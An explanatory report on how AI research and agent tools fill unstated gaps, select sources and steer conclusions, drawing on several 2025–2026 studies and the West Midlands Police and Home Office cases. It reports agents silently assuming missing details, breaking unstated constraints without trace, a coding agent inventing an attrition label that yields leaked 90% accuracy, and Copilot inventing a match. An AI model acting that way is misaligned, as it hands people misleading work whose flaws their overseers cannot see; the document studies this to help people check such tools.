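People leave a lot out when they brief a tool. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They compared the first and last versions of each question that a researcher had rewritten after a poor answer. The last version added information in 176 of 203 pairs. In 45% of those pairs, the first version lacked a limit such as a period, place or population; in 37%, it lacked a precise term; and in 33%, it lacked a preference about the answer.

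Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave the questions to three agents without telling them that anything was missing. This is how the agents reacted on one benchmark, ResearchQA, when the questions lacked all three kinds of detail.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of recognising a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
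| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Silence was the most common reaction overall for all three agents. The shares vary with the material (on another benchmark, DR Tulu stated an assumption 51% of the time), and newer models may do better.

The answers on ResearchQA scored 60% to 65% lower against the original questions. The citations that Wen and colleagues could check supported the claims about as well as before. One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the question no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu wrote largely about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked every citation in that answer could still have missed that much of it was about the wrong patients.

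Agents that carry out tasks have a similar problem with rules. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks. Each task had a complete version and versions in which the goal, context or constraint was unclear or missing. A constraint is a limit on what the agent may do, such as which files it may open. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraint was unclear or missing, that share fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

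That 73 partly reflects the study's design, which scored agents on rules that nobody had told them. The more useful result is that the finished work gave so little sign of the violations. Huang and colleagues also estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would have rescued some unfinished work but left most of the violations in place. This suggests that agents ask mainly when they are stuck, and that they can keep working without knowing a rule.

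### An attrition model with no record of who left

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed what people do when an agent fills a gap for them. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company (five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers) to think aloud while working on a task from a real hiring assessment. Each had 30 minutes and a coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data described how employees spent their working time but had no column recording who had left, known as an attrition label. The brief mentioned the missing label and included an instruction to deal with it.

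Without guidance, the agent tended to fill this gap in a way that caused *label leakage*, where the information used for a prediction already contains the answer. Suppose the data include weekly hours of meetings and email.

1. The agent needs something to predict, so it makes up a rule. Anyone with under five hours of meetings and under three hours of email counts as having left.
2. It applies the rule to every employee and stores the result as a new column.
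3. It trains a model to predict that column from the other columns, including meeting and email hours.
4. The model works out the rule, which is easy because the rule uses only columns that the model can see.
5. The agent tests the model on employees it had set aside. The same rule produced their labels too, so the model scores well again.

The notebook then shows an accuracy above 90% and lists short meeting hours as a leading sign that someone will leave. Both results describe the made-up rule, so they aren't evidence about real resignations. A sound version would exclude the columns used to create the label from the predictors and present the result as a demonstration of the method. A better one might start by requesting the personnel department's records.

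Of the 20 notebooks, 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of those had leakage. None of the 11 people who submitted them noticed. The gap was obvious at the start but much harder to see once the agent had filled it. A reader who sees a label column and a score of 90% is likely to focus wrongly on whether 90% is good enough.

Two of the researchers rated, on a five-level scale, how much of the decision-making each participant kept. Participants who kept more of it tended to produce less complete notebooks (rank correlation −0.59) but to understand the work better afterwards (+0.73). The understanding score came from five questions, such as what the label consisted of and whether the model had leakage. One designer sent two prompts, handed in a notebook with every required part, and scored zero on understanding. The second prompt asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements,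 which is a sensible check for missing parts but couldn't reveal that a part was meaningless.

The −0.59 may be due in large part to the 30-minute limit, because time spent looking at the data left less time to finish. The company normally gave candidates several days for this assessment, without AI. With a longer deadline, involvement might be much less of a disadvantage. The sample is also small, and Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

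They also compared people by self-rated experience with data science.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a fully run analysis with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which features their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Had leakage, among those who trained a model | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
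| Couldn't say whether the data had an attrition label | 3 of 8 | 5 of 12 |

Experts more often explored the data first, divided up the problem and challenged the agent's output, while novices more often pasted in the brief and accepted the result. Ma and colleagues summarise this as "experts decide, novices approve." But three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and the experts who understood least had left nearly everything to the agent. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided leakage were data scientists who had stayed closely involved. Expertise seems to help people who use it during the work, but it did little for those who meant to apply it at the end.

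A later exercise without AI suggests why a final review can miss so much. Participants read a flawed analysis and wrote down what they would change. Most caught mistakes that the text stated openly, and 70% objected to the exclusion of people who didn't use the product. But nobody caught a passage that discussed what a negative correlation would mean, even though the correlation in the output was −0.005, practically zero. To catch it, a reader had to question a sentence that seemed fine and check it against the number above.

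### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A tool can also fill a gap in its own knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from an independent testing firm, measures how often models do this with what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model that lacks the full answer gives a wrong one instead of holding back. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models share the lowest rate, 4%, on the current edition of the test, launched in October 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% on an earlier edition for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two editions'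 figures aren't strictly comparable.

The rate is a poor guide to a model's knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 41 points below its predecessor's, but it answered only modestly more questions correctly, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had a rate of 8%. Suppose one model gets 75 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 10, for a rate of 60%. Another gets 50 right, gets 2 wrong and declines 48, for a rate of 4%. The first model answers more questions correctly, but one in six of its answers is wrong and nothing marks which ones. The second leaves its user with 48 known gaps to look into. The first may be the better choice for a first draft that an expert will rework, but probably not for a memo that a director will sign after one reading.

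The test shows that an organisation can't assume its tool will indicate when it lacks an answer, and that switching models can greatly change how often it does. The test's questions have right answers, though, so it doesn't measure how a model handles an incomplete brief.

### Showing how uncertain an answer is

An obvious remedy is to have the tool display its uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this on 192 people without medical jobs, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from a chatbot's prepared answers, half of which were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one overall score, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

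| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One overall score | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the uncertainty displays reliably changed accuracy. Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. The shading reflected how probable each word was as the next word, not whether the claim was true. Scores for each step made people less sure of themselves but also less likely to consult other sources. With these scores, people opened the links in 32% of cases and searched the web in 25%, compared with 56% and 34% when no uncertainty was shown.

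Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step scores may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside help, but accuracy did not go up, which makes this less convincing. A simpler reading is that people relied on the tool's detailed uncertainty scores instead of questioning the answer themselves. If the tool scores a mistake as reliable, the display directs attention away from it. The chatbot was GPT-4o mini, an old model, and better-calibrated scores might help more.

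Another option is to split uncertainty by its source. Some comes from gaps in knowledge, which more data could close, and some from inherent randomness, which more data of the same kind can't reduce. In the night-bus trial, the missing winter figures are a gap in knowledge, while the variation between one Friday and the next is mostly randomness. The difference matters to the director because waiting three months would help with the missing figures but not with the randomness.

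*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people treat the two differently. In each of two experiments, 80 people estimated house prices, saw an AI's price range, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how much of the gap between their first estimate and the AI's figure people closed when they revised. Someone who starts at $400,000, sees advice centred on $500,000 and settles on $450,000 has a weight of 0.5.

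People gave the advice less weight as the range widened, but it made no significant difference whether the AI attributed the range to randomness or to a gap in its knowledge. In the second experiment, some people saw a single range and others also saw a separate rating for each source. Average weights were similar, at 0.48 and 0.45. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw separate ratings rejected the advice outright more often when randomness was high (p = 0.026), and the result for gaps in knowledge was borderline (p = 0.053). So separate ratings may help people notice when to discard advice. The experiments can't show whether the ratings help people decide what to find out next, because participants couldn't collect more information.

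### Uncertainty that has no score

Some professional uncertainty arises because a situation allows several legitimate interpretations, rather than from doubt about the facts. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) calls this hermeneutic uncertainty. Flynn's (2025) summary of the paper, also titled *Beyond Quantification*, gives the example of a doctor who suspects that a patient is suffering domestic abuse. A medical AI might be highly confident about the symptoms, but the doctor is unsure what the situation means and whether asking certain questions could put the patient at risk. Expressing that uncertainty as a figure such as 70% would give a false sense of clarity.

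The night-bus memo has both kinds of uncertainty. There is some probability that the operator will run short of drivers this winter, even if nobody knows it well. But whether the city should promise a service with a one-in-five chance of cancellations is a question about values, so it has no probability. If a poll found that 60% of transport officers would promise it, that wouldn't make promising it 60% likely to be correct. A tool that writes "the risk is acceptable" presents a value judgment as a finding. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) makes a similar point, that answers without hedges can leave a user unaware that any interpretation is still necessary.

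The director still needs the one-in-five estimate to think about the promise, and officials can also say "it's a matter of judgment" to avoid working out a figure they could have had. Elliott (2025) argues in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments* that uncertainty is a valuable part of human judgment in public services, but accepts that reducing it is sometimes right. The tool can estimate the chance of cancellations, set out the arguments for and against a promise, and leave the director to decide whether that chance is acceptable. Delacroix and colleagues want the members of each profession to work out together which kinds of uncertainty their tools should express and how, instead of leaving this to engineers.

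### Keeping the ranking with the person

The officer can take back much of this choice by writing down a ranking of unknowns before reading any of the tool's output. The list needs only three to five things that could change the recommendation, most serious first. For the night buses, it might read "drivers, passenger numbers, winter". Like the officer's dated note, it keeps the tool from setting the starting point. One expert in the study by Ma and colleagues, who finished little of the notebook but understood all of it, described being drawn towards the AI's output and away from their original thinking.

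The officer then compares the ranking with the draft. If drivers come first in the ranking but don't appear in the memo, the memo needs work, however well it reads. The tool may also raise something the officer hadn't thought of, so it is worth letting it make its own list afterwards. People's rankings have gaps too. Eight of Ma and colleagues' 20 participants couldn't say whether the data had an attrition label, although the answer was in the brief.

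The tool's list should be an *assumption log*, which records each gap the AI filled by itself, what it assumed, and what would change if that assumption were wrong.

| Gap | What the tool assumed | What changes if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No plan for staffing the buses | The operator has enough drivers | The city can't run the service it promises |
| Two passenger counts | The operator's is right | 360 a night becomes 320, still above the required 300 |
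| Two festival weekends in the data | They count as normal nights | 360 becomes 320, or 280 if the survey is also right |
| No winter figures | Winter resembles autumn | Unknown, and three more months of data would tell |

The last column is the most useful because it lets a busy reader find the entry that matters. Without it, the assumptions that drive the result are as hard to find in a log of thirty as they were on page 31.

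Logging assumptions doesn't make them better. Wen and colleagues found that, in three of four conditions, runs where the agent stated its assumptions lost more quality than runs where it showed no sign of recognising the gap. They suggest that agents state assumptions mainly when a question is badly unclear, so these may have been the harder cases. Either way, a log entry gives someone a reason to look at the gap but doesn't resolve it.

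The log will also miss every gap that the tool didn't register. A colleague can find some of these gaps by comparing the result with the brief and the source files and marking anything that comes from neither. Wen and colleagues suggest that software could make a similar check. When they removed details from a question, more of the words in the agents' searches came from neither the question nor any document the agents had found. A rise in such words could be a warning that the brief is incomplete.

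Some gaps are serious enough that work should stop until a person has dealt with them. A *checkpoint* is a point at which work must stop until a person has made or confirmed a named choice. An instruction such as "stop if you are unsure" makes a weak checkpoint, because it depends on the tool recognising the gap, and most of the runs in the table from Wen and colleagues showed no sign of that. The condition should sit somewhere the tool can't change or skip:

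- A script compares the two passenger counts and halts if they differ by more than 5%.
- The memo template has a field for driver availability that only the officer's account can fill in.
- The tool has no permission to send email, so a person has to send the memo.
- In a prediction task, the analysis can't start until someone has named the source of the label.

Huang and colleagues ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its files and tools, and found that the rate of clarifying questions varied more between harnesses than between models. A department that can't choose its model may still be able to choose or configure the harness.

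### When to ask and when to assume

A tool that asked about everything would be useless, and people who get too many questions soon start approving without reading. A tool can ask fewer questions and do just as well if it chooses them carefully. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask software users only questions they can answer and whose answers affect the task. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, although the users were simulated.

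A simple rule covers many cases. Ask if

p × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the assumption is wrong, *L* is the time lost if it is, and *c* is the time the question takes. Suppose a wrong assumption would waste 8 hours and a question takes 15 minutes, including the interruption. With a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.10 × 480 minutes, or 48 minutes, so the tool should ask. With a 2% chance, the expected loss is 9.6 minutes, so it should assume and put the assumption in the log. The two sides balance at about 3%.

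The question is no longer quite worth asking if there is only a 30% chance that the officer knows the answer, because it then saves 0.3 × 48 minutes, or about 14. It may be worth asking someone else. Making an assumption also risks less time if the officer reads the log early. If the officer would spot the mistake after one hour instead of eight, a 10% risk means an expected loss of 6 minutes, and a line in the log is enough.

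Small risks also add up. Suppose four independent assumptions each have a 2% chance of ruining the same 8 hours of work. None of them alone justifies a 15-minute question, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, so the expected loss is 37 minutes. A 15-minute conversation that settles all four is therefore worthwhile. A tool that applies the rule to one gap at a time will never suggest that conversation, so it is better to collect the questions and ask them together before the main work begins.

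The weak point is *p*. If the tool estimates it, the tool is again deciding which uncertainty matters, and when it misses a gap it in effect sets *p* to zero. The department can instead estimate *p* for each kind of gap from its own records. If officers overruled the tool's choice of data source in 3 of the last 30 memos they checked closely, 10% is a reasonable starting estimate for that kind of gap.

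The rule also counts only working time. That is fine for an assumption about which months a chart covers, because the worst outcome is a day of rework. But if the city promises buses that have no drivers, the people waiting at a stop at two in the morning are the ones harmed, so the officer should ring the operator whatever the result of the calculation.

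## When the tool decides which sources to trust

When the officer rings the operator about drivers, the officer is choosing the source. The tool chose the sources for the rest of the June memo, and the officer saw only the result.

### From the question to the citation

A research or summary tool narrows its material in seven steps. Products differ in how much of this process they show, but the officer can usually see something like the following.

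| Step | What the tool selects | What the officer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The words to search for | Sometimes shown during the search, seldom in the memo |
| Retrieval | The documents that match | Perhaps a list of matches, but not what failed to match |
| Ranking | Which matches come first | The order at most, rarely the reason for it |
| Reading | Which files to open, and how much of each | File names in a log, if the tool keeps one |
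| Keeping | Which facts go into its notes | Nothing, unless it saves the notes |
| Resolving conflicts | Which of two figures to use | Nothing, unless the memo mentions both |
| Citing | Which sources to name | Everything |

The driver shortage on page 31 could have dropped out at any of the first five steps. A better query would fix the problem if the tool searched for "drivers" and the attachment uses the word "staffing", but not if the tool read only the first 20 pages.

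Small losses also add up. If each of those five steps keeps 90% of the relevant material, only 59% (0.9⁵) is left when the tool starts comparing figures, though every citation in the memo could still be accurate.

Experienced users find it hard to see how an AI tool chooses its sources. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers think aloud while using AI tools to explore literature and develop ideas. Participants struggled to work out where the output came from because the tools didn't show how they had retrieved it. The output's confident tone also made it harder to tell which parts most needed checking.

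### Finding a fact without using it

Even if the tool did read page 31, the driver shortage may not have affected its recommendation. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested this with company filings. For each of 12 American companies, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific financial risk, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They put the paragraph into a condensed filing and asked a language model whether to buy or sell. They then replaced the paragraph with each of five neutral ones of the same length and asked again:

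influence = judgment with the warning − average judgment with the neutral paragraphs

Next they added unrelated accounting and legal text until the document grew from 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 128,000, about the length of a novel. The information about the company never changed. In separate runs, they asked the model directly what was in the filing about the risk.

The main model was Qwen3.5, a fairly small model with 9 billion parameters. The commercial model, Qwen3.8-max, estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, so the two columns of influence measure different judgments, though both are in percentage points.

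| Document length in tokens | Influence on the small model's probability of selling | Influence on the commercial model's default estimate | Companies for which the small model could state the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +3.2 | +6.06 | 12 of 12 |
| 8,000 | +0.5 | +3.79 | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | +0.1 | +4.59 | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | +0.4 | +3.15 | 12 of 12 |

In the longest documents, the small model could still report the risk for every company, but the warning influenced its advice no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. It could also still rank risks fairly well, judging the more serious of two versions of a warning as worse 79% of the time, down from 93% in short documents. But its probability of selling differed by only 4 percentage points between the mildest and most serious versions, down from 23 in short documents.

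The evidence on the commercial model is weaker. Its response at 128,000 tokens was also hard to distinguish from the effect of an irrelevant paragraph, but the fall from 6.06 to 3.15 could be chance (p = 0.199). A larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model started at 10.5 points and kept 3.4 at full length. Stronger models than these may lose less.

In an exploratory test, Liu and Liu took 20 real filings and removed a disclosure that the company itself had written. Removing it from a short excerpt changed the larger model's judgment by 3.7 points on average, although the confidence interval narrowly included zero. Removing it from the complete filing changed the judgment by 0.0 points, and the model could state the disclosed facts in all 20 cases.

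The paper is an early draft, and it measures influence rather than good judgment. Nobody knows how many points a given warning deserves. But if a warning changes the model's score in a short document, it is hard to defend the same warning having no effect after someone adds unrelated text, since nothing about the company has changed.

A correct answer about what page 31 says about drivers shows the officer that the tool can find the shortage, but not that it took the shortage into account. A better test is to ask for the recommendation several times with page 31 and several times with a neutral page of the same length in its place, because answers vary between runs. If the advice never changes, the officer should ask why the driver shortage made no difference to a recommendation about a bus service.

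### What summaries drop

Tools often handle long material by summarising it in pieces and working from the notes. When Liu and Liu had the small model do this, the warning lost its influence even in the shortest documents, because the model usually left it out of the notes. Each note had limited space, and the model filled it with revenue, expenses and cash from the start of the section. The warning was missing from all 24 sets of notes at 2,000 tokens and from 21 of 24 at 128,000.

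Their experiments also suggest that repetition adds weight. Repeating the warning four times increased its influence somewhat, although it never recovered its full effect in the longest documents. This added weight is worrying for web research, where ten pages may repeat one press release. Order also mattered for one version of the small model. The same warning made selling more likely when the unrelated text came after the filing and less likely when it came before. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this.

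Similar sources can interfere with each other. When the added text consisted of other companies' risk warnings, the commercial model's response to the warning about the company being assessed fell from 5.5 points to 3.7 in short documents. At 8,000 tokens the response turned negative, so bad news lowered the estimated chance of default. The small model didn't show this pattern. The result suggests that a model can fail to keep several similar reports in a folder separate, but it is little evidence of how a model picks between two conflicting passenger counts, because these sources didn't contradict each other.

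Asking the small model a specific question about the risk worked best. It first answered from the filing, with amounts, and then made its recommendation with that answer directly above the final question and the full filing still available. The warning then had an influence of 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens. Pasting the original paragraph into the same place did little. A short factual statement written by the researchers worked about as well as the model's own answer, so the officer could write one. Since 8.5 points is more than the warning's original 3.2, the method may also make a model overreact to whatever someone asks about.

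The officer has to know what to ask, and can take the questions from their ranking of unknowns. If "drivers" is at the top, the officer asks what information the folder contains about driver numbers before asking for a recommendation.

### Three checks on a citation

People who say they have checked the sources may mean any of three things:

- *The source exists.* Someone has found the report, and the title, date and author match.
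- *The source supports the claim.* Someone has read the relevant passage, and it says what the memo says, about the same people and period, and just as strongly.
- *The right sources were considered.* Someone has looked for other evidence that could change the conclusion.

Suppose the June memo cites the operator's report for 360 passengers a night. The report exists and gives that figure, so the citation passes the first two checks. A memo that cites the street survey for 320 passes them too. If both memos also exclude the two festival weekends, the first memo's figure falls to 320 and the second's to 280, on opposite sides of the required 300. A reviewer could confirm every citation in both memos and still not know which to believe.

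Checking the citations more carefully can't solve this, because confirming that each cited source exists and supports its claim doesn't reveal which sources the memo omits. A tool could even score better on these checks by leaving out a source that is awkward to quote. To check the selection, a reviewer has to look for sources outside the memo, which takes longer and has no obvious stopping point.

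### The Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban

West Midlands Police failed all three checks in its advice on Aston Villa's match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, due to be played in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city's safety advisory group, which advises the council on events, decided that no away fans should attend. The force had recommended this, partly because it expected protests and partly because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

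After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and its chair asked the police for a written report. The report said that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the Home Secretary, the chief inspector of constabulary wrote that one interviewee traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (Cooke, 2026). The letter lists seven other inaccuracies in the report. The table shows which checks could have caught the invented match, two of the other inaccuracies and a gap in the police's research.

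| What the police wrote or did | What the inspectors found | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Said that Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match | The source exists |
| Said that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group | The source supports the claim |
| Said that 5,000 officers policed the disorder | Dutch police gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200 | The source supports the claim |
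| Consulted only Dutch police about the fans | The club had played more recently in other countries | The right sources were considered |

Copilot didn't produce all of these errors. The chief constable later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption", and officers decided whom to consult. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view, had influenced the police's assessment. The force had already assessed official Dutch reports that contradicted the story about the river.

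The group hadn't seen the invented match when it made its original decision, so that error alone doesn't explain the ban. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, found that AI had influenced the advice earlier. On 10 October, a senior officer sent the group's chair a letter with questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. Senior officers later gave both the group and Parliament inaccurate information from Copilot. The group didn't challenge the police enough, although the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

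The police had a unit for checking such material. Cooke found that some information in the 24 October report never went through that unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing the report. An AI search result therefore reached a formal document without the checks that an informant's tip should get.

It also took the force months to establish where the match came from. In December, the chief constable told Parliament it came from "social media scraping". In January, he said that it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. He corrected this days later. The committee accepted that he hadn't known but criticised him for not finding out. With a saved list of searches, the force would have found the source quickly.

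The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The article also says the inspectorate recommended thorough checks on AI-assisted intelligence and human verification of AI-generated material used by safety advisory groups. The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, said in August 2026 that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

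Verification and a ban on AI would both have helped with the invented match, but neither would have led anyone to ring the police in another country where Maccabi had played.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office planned its use of AI in asylum cases and tested it first. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworkers who decide the claims.

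The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. The first gave the tool to 60 caseworkers and the second to 45, and in each pilot 15 caseworkers worked without it. Those with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts. In a sample of decisions, quality was similar in both groups. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions.

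But specialists had read every summary before any caseworker used it, and had removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The comparison of decision quality covered only the approved summaries, so it can't show what happens when the rejected ones reach a caseworker. The interviews are also weak evidence about influence, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial didn't notice how far their agent had steered them.

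In the evaluation survey, 23% of respondents weren't fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people responded, so that is probably six people. More importantly, the summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the interview to check it, and some said this was why the tool saved them little time.

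The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, a minister had answered a written question about error rates with figures from the 2024 pilot (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Documents obtained by the campaign group Open Rights Group suggest that the rate may now be higher. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. If the sample was random, the rate for all summaries is probably between 16% and 28%. But the department hasn't published its marking form, so the 22% and the pilot's 9% may reflect different standards.

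According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, subject experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The small share does not by itself make estimates of the error rate imprecise, because precision depends mostly on how many summaries the experts check. But it does mean that experts corrected almost none of the faulty ones. Regular use has mostly replaced the pilot's safeguard for each claimant with a way of estimating how often summaries are faulty.

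The department responds that the summary doesn't replace anything. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" and that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

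Whether that answer is good enough depends on how caseworkers read. They can notice what the summary left out if they study the full transcript, but probably won't if they read the summary first and then skim the transcript for confirmation. The pilot's figures imply about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and 49 with it. The evaluation doesn't show whether the 23-minute saving came from easier reading or from less reading.

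According to a legal opinion reported by the immigration law network EIN, the tools write new text instead of only indexing or organising the original, which makes omissions hard to spot. An index listing "threats, pages 12 and 38" would also involve selection, but it would send the caseworker back to the claimant's own words.

Claimants would be good at spotting omissions because they know what they said. Illingworth notes that they can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. Showing them the summary would give the department a check on selection that its experts can't provide at that scale.

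### Source rules and a log of exclusions

The simplest defence is to decide what counts as a good source before seeing what the sources say. Someone who sets the rules afterwards can easily find a respectable reason to prefer whichever source agrees with them. For the night-bus memo, the officer might write:

- Read every file in the folder to the last page, including attachments.
- Where two counts differ, report both and don't average them.
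- Treat the operator's passenger figures as coming from an interested party.
- Trace repeated claims to their origin and count them once.
- Stop if there is no source on driver numbers.

These rules are also judgment calls, and the officer makes them their own by writing them down. They may turn out to be wrong. If the street survey took place during a strike, for example, the officer can change the rule about counts and record the date and reason, so that readers can tell the change came after the figures.

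The tool also needs to keep a list of the sources it didn't use. Researchers doing systematic reviews in medicine already record which studies they exclude and why.

| Source | How far it got | Reason given | Could it change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street survey | Opened, not used | Smaller sample | Yes, if the festival weekends also come out |
| Operator's report, from page 21 | Not read | File too long | Yes, the driver shortage is on page 31 |
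| Residents' petition from 2019 | Found, not opened | Too old | Probably not |

Software should fill in the first two columns by comparing the folder's contents with a record of what the tool opened, since a model's own account of what it read may be wrong. The third column needs more suspicion, because a model can write a plausible reason for any exclusion after the fact. The officer should treat "smaller sample" as a proposal, and might reject it if they think a smaller independent count is worth more than a larger one from the company that runs the buses.

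The log works well for a folder, where somebody can list all the contents, but less well for the web. A search program can save every result it received, including the ones the model ignored, but it can't list documents that no query returned.

### Estimating what a search missed

A second search can give a rough idea of how many sources are missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

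Suppose the tool finds 40 relevant sources on night buses. A colleague searches separately and finds 30, of which 20 are also on the tool's list. The tool therefore found 20 of the colleague's 30, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of everything, its 40 sources are two thirds of the total, so about 60 exist:

estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The two searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different sources, so together they missed about 10. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70, so they may have missed none or as many as 20.

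The method assumes that finding a source in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two searches by the same model break that assumption because the model tends to use similar words, query the same index and choose the same kinds of document each time, much as the agent in Anthropic's trial made the same choices in 91% of runs when nobody steered it. The searches then overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate. If 28 of the 30 sources matched instead of 20, the formula would estimate about 43 sources in total. The two searches would have found 42 of those, so the work would look almost complete.

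The error can also be impossible to detect from the numbers. Suppose 100 relevant sources exist, but 40 of them are council minutes that the model's usual queries never return. Two runs search the other 60, and one finds 40 while the other finds 30, with 20 in common, as before. The formula again gives 60, which is right for the sources the model can reach. Together the runs found 50 sources, so the estimate implies that they missed 10, when they actually missed 50.

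The second search should therefore be very different from the first. A colleague who hasn't seen the tool's results should choose their own words and use another search engine or a library catalogue. Both searches need the same definition of a relevant source, or the overlap means nothing. But the searches can differ too much. If one covers only newspapers and the other only council records, they will barely overlap, and the formula will give a huge estimate of the number of missing sources.

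The count also gives every source equal weight, although one page about drivers may matter more than ten newspaper articles. Reading the 10 sources that the colleague found and the tool didn't is therefore the most useful part of the exercise. If one of them would change the recommendation, the memo needs more work, whatever the estimate is.

Searching again for every memo would use up much of the time the tool saves, so a department can pick memos at random, perhaps one in ten, and search again for those. It should record how often the second search finds something that would have changed the result. If that never happens in 20 memos, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, so the department should keep checking. Memos that could cause serious harm need a second search every time, because a random sample will skip most of them.

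## When the tool proposes the conclusion

Even if a second search shows that the June memo uses good sources, the memo still ends by recommending that the trial be extended. An officer who starts with the finished memo mostly checks whether anything in it is wrong, whereas one who starts with the folder and an empty page has to list the options, compare them and choose one.

Asking that question reveals mistakes, but a well-made case for either option may contain none. Two officers who look only for faults will each approve the memo they receive, even if one memo makes a sound case for extending the trial and the other makes a sound case for collecting three more months of data.

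### How a finished proposal steers its reader

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence. The roll influenced the sentence, although everyone could see it was irrelevant. The memo's figure of 360 passengers a night is relevant, so its influence is probably stronger. An officer who starts from 360 and takes something off for the festival weekends may think 340 is cautious, when even 300 may have seemed generous to an officer who started from 280.

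The first draft also influences which questions people consider. Requarth points out that a writer can reject every suggestion from an AI tool and still be working on the problems it raised. An officer who disputes the memo's sentence about winter is still thinking about winter, and may never consider the drivers.

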